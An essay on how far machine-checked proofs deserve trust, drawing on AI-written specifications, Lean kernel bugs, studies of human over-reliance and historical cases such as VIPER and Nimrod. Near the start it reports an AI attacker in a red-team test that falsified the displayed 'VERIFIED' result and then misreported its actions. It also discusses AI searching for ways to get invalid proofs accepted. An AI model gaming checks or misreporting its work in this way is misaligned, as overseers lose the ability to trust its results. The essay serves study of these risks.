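Another error would have gotten past even a perfect checker. A new solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. If a user assumed that x is 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed that x is 2, Sundance reported a contradiction and supplied a proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. One of the verified checkers accepted the proof because it was valid, even though the user had asked only whether x could be 2.

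The agents' specifications had defects too. The most troublesome specification described the internal language that a verifier called Verus uses to express the claims to be proved. It failed four of its six reviews, while the agents' own validation program reported complete success every time. In the fourth round, the reviewer built a file that two parts of the system read differently, and the system certified a false claim.

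These reviewers were AI agents. A person judged whether each specification expressed what was intended, but agents searching for counterexamples found the defects that Philipp describes in detail. Human reading may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems, even when there is little to read. The AI reviewers were not fully independent either, because nearly all of them ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the specifications. Philipp warns that separate runs can share mistakes, as separate teams of programmers do.

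Philipp also reports a test with deliberately planted defects, in which the verified checkers rejected every false proof. But the ordinary programs that enforced the rules around them let through all seven meaningless tests and two of three attempts to edit a specification that was supposed to be frozen. One AI attacker changed the code that displays the result, so that under a certain setting the screen showed "VERIFIED" for a proof the checker had rejected. In its final report, the agent stated that it had created nothing. Philipp's repairs stopped all the planted defects when he ran the test again, but he notes that this doesn't show the repairs would stop new ones.

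### Specifications that leave things out

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI writes specifications for everyday programming. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair the faults described in 500 real bug reports from public software projects. A repair counted as successful if it passed hidden tests. In some settings Claude also had to prove its repair correct, using one of three verification tools. The table gives the percentage of successful repairs.

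| What Claude had to do | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault without help | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Write its own specification first | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| The same, and prove the repair meets it | 84.0 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| Work from a correct specification | 96.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| The same, and prove the repair meets it | 95.0 | 94.0 | 93.6 |

A correct specification raised the success rate to 95.1% on average. Part of that gain came from learning where the fault was, since telling Claude only the location raised the rate to 88.2%. A specification Claude wrote for itself made almost no difference.

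To find out why, the researchers had Claude write only the specifications. A panel of three language models then tried to break each one, for example by finding a faulty program that satisfied it. A specification passed only if a majority of the panel accepted it on all five criteria. The pass rates were 46.0%, 60.0% and 61.4%, depending on the verification tool. By far the most common failing, found in 42.5% of specifications, was that they described some functions correctly but left out others that the bug report also concerned. A specification for the grid would have the same flaw if it covered power lines correctly but omitted transformers.

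Requiring proofs against such specifications lowered the success rate by only 0.1 points on average. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that formal specifications catch what tests miss, but specifications that are too weak would give the same result. When auditors examined repairs Claude had made without help, they found counterexamples that cut the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. Nearly a third of the repairs that passed the tests were therefore flawed (the paper's figure of 26.8% is the share of all 500 reports). If Claude's repairs were about as faulty when it wrote its own specifications, the proofs let most of the faults through.

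The panel's judgements correlated with the test results. Specifications failed the audit 92.3% of the time when the accompanying repair had failed its tests, and 50.5% of the time when it had passed. The second figure is high enough to worry anyone who relies on the specification as well as the code. Ma and colleagues treat the verdicts as evidence rather than proof because the auditors are language models.

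### Can AI fool the proof checker?

Proof checkers are short programs, but AI systems searching for proofs test them much harder. Errors in Lean were found several times in 2026.

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that it relied on a bug in Lean that let a user derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a repair for the most dangerous part about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

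Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The false proof used an option that adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. The tick on the screen does not show this extra assumption, but a reader who knew to have Lean list everything the theorem depends on would have seen it.

Two other bugs, both repaired in July, were in the kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program alongside the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat. The second was more serious because a proof that exploited it could pass even the procedure recommended for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Ramana Kumar used it, with AI assistance, to make Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem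 about whole numbers. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to their account, which skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The usual defence is a second checker written by other people. One such checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had a different one at the time, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). Two checkers protect well against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to hit both flaws at once, but less well against an AI that is searching for a way to get an invalid proof accepted.

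These episodes are still a fairly good argument for small checkers. Unlike an assumption about the weather, the bugs were specific enough for people to find, reproduce and repair quickly.

### "Checked in Lean"

Mathematicians had a practical reason to welcome this, since nobody can personally verify every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Lean also lets people who have never met work on the same proof, since each can rely on the checker instead of the others' reputations. Until recently, though, translating a proof into Lean took a lot of expert work. By November 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) could offer instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model.

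"Checked in Lean" became a public mark of authority in the same year. In September, Anthropic completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for proof assistants (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

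About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of errors. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

That fact is weak evidence for Lean because it involves only three papers. If errors were equally common in both groups, three independent errors would all fall among the papers without code about 17% of the time. If the three errors had a common source, the chance would be about 55%. A common source is plausible because the post attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error. The better argument for Lean is that its kernel checks every step, so a sign error can't survive in anything the code actually proves.

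The code published with a paper does not always prove the paper's main theorem. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had described the code as going with the papers and never claimed that it proved every main theorem, but readers could assume that it did.

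OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December is a major result whose Lean proof covers only part of what the accompanying papers claim. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. One exception is enough to refute it, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. The six papers go further and include a result that infinitely many such exceptions exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes the Lean proof from the papers' broader claims.

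Running the check can also be hard. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When the company asked the author of the Xena post to examine it, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until he had compiled it. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. Most readers of this proof will have to rely on someone else's report of the result.

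Some of Lean's strongest supporters worry about the pace of formalization. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but think a careless one would probably do "lasting damage".

### Why the authority is better founded in mathematics

A theorem in pure mathematics needs only two of the five conditions behind a certificate for the power grid. The checker must be sound, and the formal statement must match what mathematicians mean. If both hold, the theorem is itself the claim people wanted to establish, because there is no physical system to model incorrectly and no change in the climate can make the theorem out of date.

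The formal statement can still be wrong, and checking it can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. The theorem says that every mathematical object of a certain kind appears on a certain list. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. When the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

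If someone defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and a sound checker would not accept a proof of it. The post gives a smaller example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation that allows any natural number is false, because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Anyone who tried to prove that version would fail and look for the reason.

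Mistakes that make a statement too weak don't show up this way. If the list included too many groups, the theorem would still be true but less informative. Mathematicians can still catch some of these mistakes, because they know the theorem they want and can compare the Lean version with it, as readers did with Corollary 5.4.

The dangerous mistakes in safety specifications are mostly of this second kind. More plans satisfy a specification that omits the hospital, so proofs become easier to find. Leaving cold fronts out of the world model also makes it easier to prove the grid safe. In both cases the theorem is true, Lean would accept it, and an AI rewarded for finding proofs would have no incentive to report the omission.

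## Do people trust a verdict more because it is formal?

A proof checker can't detect that a specification omits something important, so a person has to. People might check the specification less carefully once they have heard the word "proved", or the word might mean nothing to them. Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*, pointed out that nobody had studied how verification affects the people who use verified software. A few researchers have since tried to study this, and others have tested how well people can check a specification.

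### A green icon and an invented certifier

The first studies concerned password managers. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, put a green icon beside certain features of an existing password manager and told ten people that it stood for formal verification. Six understood that it applied to the password generator and the storage. Three thought the whole product was verified, and one of them gave as a reason that the icon appeared in several places. Ten people from the researchers' own network are too few to give a reliable rate, but Cryspen's tagline could lead people to the same mistake.

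The main study was an online survey of 200 people with an average age of 26. It asked whether each of seven attractive features would make people more willing to use a password manager. About as many people agreed for "mathematically correct" (86.5%) as for "easy to use" (87.0%). For certification by the "Password Manager Security Group", which the researchers had invented, 76.5% agreed. Most differences between pairs of features were not statistically significant.

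People evidently agree easily when asked such questions. The wording also encouraged agreement by calling the product's features "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". When asked for reasons, 67 participants mentioned mathematics, and one wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". The survey therefore shows that people like the idea of a proof, but not that they would check less once they had one.

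### Investing with a verified adviser

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring reliance. Its 520 participants, all in Germany, imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser should invest. Some got a human adviser. The rest got an AI called FinBot and were told either nothing about quality checks, that FinBot had a certificate from TÜV (a German body best known for inspecting cars), or that FinBot had been formally proven to work correctly.

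| Average for each group | No checks | Certified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Feeling of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

Verification did not raise trust. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% range for its effect from a fall of 0.34 points to a rise of 0.10, so a large increase is unlikely. The effect on investment is less clear. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified adviser and €50,000 with each of the other two versions of FinBot, which Tausch and colleagues see as a hint that a proof affects behaviour without affecting what people report. But the difference was not significant, and the data are consistent with people investing anywhere from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more on average with the verified adviser.

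The feeling of knowing how FinBot works did increase, by about half a standard deviation from the first group to the third. That is slightly worrying, because the description of the proof explained almost nothing about how FinBot chooses investments. People who feel they understand a system may see less reason to look into it, although the experiment didn't test this.

The money was imaginary, which may have made participants careless. They may also have skimmed the description or not known what a formal proof is. The text on verification included a warning that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. Real marketing would probably leave that warning out.

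Research on other quality labels is mixed too. According to Tausch and colleagues, a 2024 study found that people rated a seal for formal verification as more important than seals for transparency or training data, yet labels of this kind did not increase their trust. Some studies of online shops found that seals increased trust. In one from 1999, a seal covering a shop's business and security practices led customers to expect better products, even though it did not cover product quality.

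### An equation that means nothing

Participants in the FinBot experiment only heard that a proof existed, whereas those in Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012) saw actual mathematics. Eriksson recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees and had them rate two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about job seekers with criminal records. He chose one of the two at random and added a sentence from an unrelated paper about reaction times. The sentence mentioned "a mathematical model" and included an equation whose symbols referred to nothing in the abstract.

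| Field of degree | People | Extra points for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and comes almost entirely from people without a technical degree. Eriksson suspects that they could not evaluate the equation and gave it the benefit of the doubt, but he acknowledges that the groups may differ in more than mathematical training. Readers may also have given the researchers credit for building a model at all, in which case a sentence without symbols might have worked as well.

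Rating an abstract a few points higher is very different from approving a plan for a power grid. Still, a minister or company director who receives the grid's certificate is more likely to resemble the humanities graduates than the mathematicians. The engineers should be harder to impress, so the next question is whether they can find the flaws.

### Can people recognise a bad specification?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence points against it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied on AI more when its output took more effort to check, and in which explanations could increase reliance whether or not the AI was right. Both findings suggest that people may rely too much on certificates, whose assumptions take a lot of work to check and usually come with an explanation.

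Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested something close to this question in an experiment with 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals. The participants saw short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. They had to decide whether each assertion was correct, and half of the assertions were incorrect.

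In one example, the function should return the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The faulty assertion kept the duplicate from the first list, so it accepted [1, 1] instead of the correct answer. Only 10% of people shown this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those shown the correct version recognised that it was right.

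Across all the functions, participants recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, no better than chance. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 either way. More experienced programmers did no better. Participants who caught an error took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed one took 97.

These rates make human approval weak evidence. Suppose one specification in ten is wrong. Reviewers like these would approve 51% of the wrong ones and 74% of the right ones, so the share of wrong specifications among those they approve would be

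(0.10 × 0.51) / (0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.74) ≈ 7%.

The review would have reduced the error rate from 10% to 7%.

Plain-English comments did not help overall. People were less accurate with vague comments, which left out something the assertion required, than with exact ones. Vague comments also raised their confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. A one-line summary of a certificate is almost certain to leave something out in the same way.

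In this experiment, an "incorrect" assertion was one that rejected a right answer, a mistake that a failed proof tends to expose. Participants also judged whether assertions left something out, but their ratings of completeness had a correlation of only 0.18 with an independent measure based on how many planted bugs each assertion could detect. That correlation was statistically significant but far too weak for anyone to depend on. Kaufman and Murali write that developers have an intuitive understanding of how complete an assertion is, which is more optimistic than their data support.

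The experiment also does not establish that the participants were deferring to a machine, because nobody judged human-written assertions for comparison. Errors in logic are hard to find whether a person or a machine makes them. The assertions came from old models, though that matters less in a study of human judgement.

### Looking for one plan that works

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on a task much like an operator's. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always stay away from this area until you reach that one". Each person saw 30 positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a set of rules for the blue team's robots. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. Correct answers earned money.

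Average accuracy was 45%. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid. Participants did well on the valid sets and badly on those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped when they found one winning plan, although proving a rule set valid required checking all the plans it allowed.

Translating the formulas into English made people more comfortable but not significantly more accurate. Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 who called themselves familiar with the subject were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described formal specifications as understandable to people, and found that none had tested this on anyone but the paper's own authors.

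A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried active learning, a standard teaching method. Accuracy averaged 65%, but people who learned actively, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than people who didn't. Both experiments used a task that was new to all the participants, and neither showed them a proof, so the results measure people's ability to catch a flaw but not how formality affects it.

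Experts with time and the original text beside them do better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on turning descriptions of programs into Lean specifications, one author read all 300 problems in a test set and found 12 of the 14 known errors in the specifications. In nine cases, someone had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement without the error coming to light. Attempts at proof exposed the other five errors, of which the reader had found three. Five is a very small sample, but it is a fairer test of the reader than the full 14, most of which are known only because the reader found them.

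Experts also disagree about whether a formal statement matches the original. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), reviewers compared AI-written Lean statements with the textbook statements they were meant to translate. When two reviewers agreed, a third agreed with them 77% to 84% of the time. AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the same pairs 84% to 91% of the time. The agents also found errors, confirmed in Lean, that most of the human reviewers had missed. For example, one translation omitted the condition that a is at most b, which made the statement false.

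### People who don't take the tick at its word

Some users check what a formal proof says before they trust it more. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. When it marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted the proof did not immediately become more confident. Their confidence rose as they checked that each translated step matched what they had meant, and one of them came to feel "extremely confident that this is correct because it is verified". This is close to ideal, because Lean can check the logic but only the student knows the intended meaning.

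In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), students used ChatGPT while working in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They had an advantage over a grid operator, since they had written the proofs themselves and could recognise a bad translation. Some stayed sceptical of correct code that they didn't fully understand, but one, who was tired, "strongly trusted" ChatGPT after it produced code quickly. Fatigue is probably a better guide to how operators behave on a night shift than their answers to a questionnaire.

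People can also turn against an automated adviser after it appears to fail. Tausch and colleagues told half their participants that five years had passed and the adviser had made 10% a year, and told the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust in the two groups then differed by 1.25 standard deviations, far more than any difference between a verified and an unverified FinBot. But participants were told that the market, as well as the adviser's strategy, had contributed to the result. Tausch and colleagues had expected a verified adviser to lose more trust than the others after a loss, but the results did not clearly show this.

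If operators react in the same way, one blackout could make them abandon a gatekeeper that is still safer than human dispatchers. A few years without a blackout could instead make them trust it too much, and could contribute more to that overtrust than the proof did.

### The missing experiment

The evidence that people miss flaws in specifications is stronger than the evidence that a proof makes them miss more. None of these studies tested whether decision-makers would approve a plan when given a valid certificate based on a false assumption, though such an experiment would not be hard to design.

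Each participant plays the grid operator and has to approve or reject tomorrow's schedule. The file contains a verdict, the evidence for it, a list of assumptions, and ten years of forecasts and actual demand. In a flawed file, the evidence depends on the assumption that demand stays within 5% of forecast, but the records include several cold days when demand was more than 8% above forecast. Anyone who compares the assumption with the records can see the problem.

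The experimenters give some participants an engineer's written assessment and others a machine-checked proof with the same conclusion and assumptions. They put the assumptions either next to the verdict or deep in an appendix. Participants earn a bonus for approving a safe plan and lose a larger sum for approving one that leads to a blackout.

The main result is the share of people who reject the flawed plan and name the 5% assumption as the reason. The experimenters also have to count rejections of sound plans, because someone who rejects everything will reject every flawed plan too. Flawed files should be rare, perhaps one in ten, because people who often see errors may start to expect them. In the experiments with programmers and robots, half of the items were wrong.

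A proof deserves some extra trust because it nearly rules out calculation errors. Participants should therefore estimate separately how likely the conclusion is to follow from the assumptions and how likely the assumptions are to be true. People who see the proof should give a higher figure for the first estimate. If they also give a higher figure for the second, they are trusting the proof too much, because it contains no evidence about the weather.

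Suppose half of the participants catch the flaw in the engineer's assessment, which is about the rate at which the programmers caught bad assertions. If each person sees one flawed file, the experiment would need roughly 385 people for each kind of evidence to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% with the proof. Few grid companies could spare that many operators, so most participants would have to be engineers from other industries, with a smaller group of control-room staff for comparison.

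If the proof lowers the catch rate only when the assumptions are in the appendix, much of the problem is the certificate's layout. If it lowers the rate even with the 5% printed beside the verdict, people are treating the proof as evidence for its own premises. The proof might also make no difference, as with trust in FinBot. Individuals would then be overtrusting the verdict less because of the mathematics than because it is hard to spot what someone else has left out.

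## Why do institutions keep relying on doubtful guarantees?

Some engineers at a grid company will know how cold fronts affect demand and notice that a 5% band is too narrow. Yet organisations have kept relying on assurances that people inside or close to them knew were weak. Sometimes the people in charge believe an assurance covers more than it does. At other times they have doubts but find it convenient, because everyone they deal with uses it too. Relying on it may also protect them from blame.

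Computer scientists were arguing about how much belief a program's proof deserves long before AI could write one.

### Who reads the proof?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that even in mathematics, a proof alone isn't enough to convince people that a theorem is true. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people reuse the theorem or find a second proof. This process catches errors, though sometimes late. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese team reached contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. A third team's proof then supported the Americans.

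De Millo and colleagues thought people would never read and check program proofs, because they are long and extremely dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into a verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would read it, so people could only believe the result blindly or not at all.

De Millo and colleagues also worried that designers who feel sure a structure is right tend to remove the redundancy they built in when they were less sure, so that when it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the "Titanic effect". Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A grid company would do something similar if it sold its backup generators because every plan now came with a proof.

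Communications of the ACM printed the replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, didn't believe that a general election should decide whether a theorem is correct. W. D. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler. He added that a verifier would output not only the word "VERIFIED" but also the assumptions and what the program does if they hold. De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as even casual testing, only "the testimonials of the verifiers".

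Maurer was right about the length of proofs, since small proof checkers can now check them. Tests of CompCert and ten other compilers supplied some of the evidence that De Millo and colleagues had asked for, and their prediction that a verifier would never pass a real program was wrong. But they were right that people have to read the parts a checker can't judge, and Maurer's list of assumptions is useful only if people read it. Perhaps five people could tell whether the model of one regional grid is missing something, whereas thousands of mathematicians know what Fermat's Last Theorem should say.

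The paper itself had a lot of authority. The blog Computational Complexity (2021) reports that funding for program verification fell and that students were discouraged from entering the field. If so, an influential argument can also lead institutions to trust proofs too little. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complained that the paper had compared sensible engineering with a completely unrealistic view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

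### Can a proof cover a physical machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer made a broader objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in a physical computer. People can prove facts about an algorithm, but they know how a physical object behaves only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

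*Editorial Process Verification*, a letter from ten computer scientists in the March 1989 Communications of the ACM, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field had ever promised an absolute guarantee. The ten also feared that the article's ponderous style would lead uninformed readers to take it seriously, which is much the same worry that critics of verification have about proofs.

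Fetzer replied that he was attacking a view held by Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program could, in principle, be deduced from its text. Fetzer said that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, but that he didn't consider it useless.

The logician Jon Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* collected the more thoughtful replies. Bevier, Smith and Young accepted that a physical AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, doesn't always behave like the mathematical function. They thought the gap was too small to matter, and that denying any connection between the gate and the function would mean denying that physics can use mathematics at all. They wanted verification to give highly accurate predictions, and didn't claim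 certainty.

Barwise agreed that verification was ordinary applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is useful to the extent that the model fits the thing modelled. People go wrong when they forget that the model differs from the thing modelled, a mistake he named the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought models of computers were better than most, partly because we know quite well how programs make computers do things.

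The claim that verification is impossible has a very short refutation. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) suggested choosing a specification that is always true. One step of logic then proves that any real program meets it. This refutes the claim as Ladkin states it, but the resulting guarantee is useless because it would hold whatever the program did.

Fetzer was right that certainty is unavailable, but this hardly matters for a computer chip, because engineers designed the chip to behave like its model. Barwise's defence is weaker for a power grid, which depends on weather and customers that nobody designed. In *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, a review of a book on the history of these arguments, Clayton wrote that to a working programmer Fetzer's critique "smacks of philosophers dancing on pinheads". He found the 1979 paper still convincing,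 because real specifications are messy and keep changing.

### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for use in systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991) writes in *The fangs of the VIPER* that it was the first microprocessor sold with a claim that its design had been proved correct.

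Viper's designers had described the chip at several levels of detail, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates. A complete formal proof would have had to connect every level to the next, and nobody ever finished one. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked on the upper levels with a program that checked her proofs. She called her 1987 report *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor: The First Level*. In the title of the 1988 sequel, she claimed only "correctness properties" of the next level down.

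Cohn also explained that even complete verification relates one model to another, a point set out in Goguen's textbook *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2006). One model describes the chip and the other describes what its designers intended, and neither captures everything about its subject. A manufacturing fault, an unsteady power supply or an ageing component can make a real chip fail without affecting either model. Cohn warned that the word "verified" must never "confer a false sense of security". Goguen went further, suggesting that knowingly making misleading claims about a critical system should perhaps be a crime.

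MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) describes the lawsuit that followed. Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER technology from the Ministry of Defence, sold fewer products than it had hoped. In 1991 it sued the ministry, alleging that the claims of proof had misled it. The ministry contested this. Charter went out of business before the trial, so the court never ruled on what counts as a proof.

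MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, found two main conceptions of proof among specialists. Logicians mean a chain of steps that each follow a formal rule, while mathematicians usually mean an argument rigorous enough to convince other mathematicians. The VIPER microprocessor had no complete proof of the first kind, but its defenders could argue that formal proofs at some levels of the design and careful checks at others amounted to the second kind. A customer who heard the word "proved" couldn't tell which kind the seller meant.

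Cohn had published the proof's limits, but far fewer people read her technical reports than the marketing, and sellers gain little by explaining how the two differ. If Charter's allegation was true, Charter relied on the proof because it believed something false about it, and lost money when it learned more.

An AI gatekeeper would make this harder to correct in one respect. VIPER was a single fixed design, and a specialist could spend years working out what its proof covered, whereas the grid's gatekeeper would issue a new certificate every evening. But all those certificates would depend on one world model, so someone like Cohn could still describe most of their limits at once by studying that model.

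### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct near a fuel tank. Engineers had first fitted the duct in about 1969, and later changes to the aircraft had made it more dangerous.

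The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a set of documents meant to show, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. BAE Systems, the aerospace company responsible for the aircraft's design, prepared much of it in the early 2000s. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, and a team at the Ministry of Defence was the customer.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and didn't give the ministry these figures when it presented the work as finished in 2004. QinetiQ approved BAE's reports without having read them. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards on an inadequate basis. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have found the danger from the duct and prevented the accident.

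He also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. But thirty years of successful flights can't rule out a fault that causes a disaster only when several unlucky events coincide.

Some people at BAE knew how many hazards were still open, and QinetiQ could have found out by reading the documents. The ministry accepted assurances from both, and the crews had no practical way to check them.

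The Nimrod safety case contained no formal proof, and a proof checker would have prevented one of these failures. A checker rejects a proof with 40% of its steps missing, but only if somebody runs it, and Cryspen's build system did not always do so. But a checker can't detect that the model omits a hot duct. The engineers who build a gatekeeper's world model have to search for hazards much as BAE should have done, and they can do it just as badly.

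### Sign-offs that carry no information

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), safety researchers Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people confidence out of proportion to what they learn about the system's actual safety. A team can work hard and in good faith on a long report and finish it knowing no more about the danger than when they started.

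A little probability shows how. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that an aircraft has a serious undiscovered hazard. A competent reviewer approves 95% of aircraft without such a hazard and 20% of those with one. After an approval, the chance of a hidden hazard is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

A reviewer who signs without reading might approve 95% of both kinds, so an approval leaves the chance at 10%. The signature looks the same as a competent reviewer's, and an official who assumes the reviewer was competent will feel about four times safer than he should.

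A pass from the grid's proof checker likewise provides no information about demand. If a company responds to worries about cold fronts by commissioning a second proof from the same model, it will become more confident without learning anything about them.

### A formula its users distrusted

Bankers who used the Gaussian copula knew a good deal about its faults. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks bundled loans and sold claims on each bundle in layers. The safest layer lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted, so its value depended on how strongly defaults were linked.

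The Gaussian copula describes this link with one number. In its simplest form, each borrower i gets a score

X_i = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z_i,

where M is the state of the economy, which all the borrowers share, and Z_i is the borrower's own luck. M and every Z_i are independent and follow the same standard bell curve. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which modellers choose to match that borrower's individual chance of default. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the shared economy matters.

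If each loan in a very large bundle has a 5% chance of default, a layer that loses money when more than 15% of the loans default has about a one in 440 chance of a loss at a ρ of 0.05. At a ρ of 0.2, the chance is about one in 18. Nobody can observe ρ directly, and a single number can't describe all the ways one default makes another more likely. The imaginary grid certificate had a similar weakness, because it treated power station failures as unrelated to the cold.

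MacKenzie and Spears published two papers in 2014 based on more than a hundred interviews with people in these markets. They found that nearly all the "quants", the specialists who built and ran the banks' models, kept using the Gaussian copula even though they saw its flaws. Some were scathing about it, and some said it wasn't really a model.

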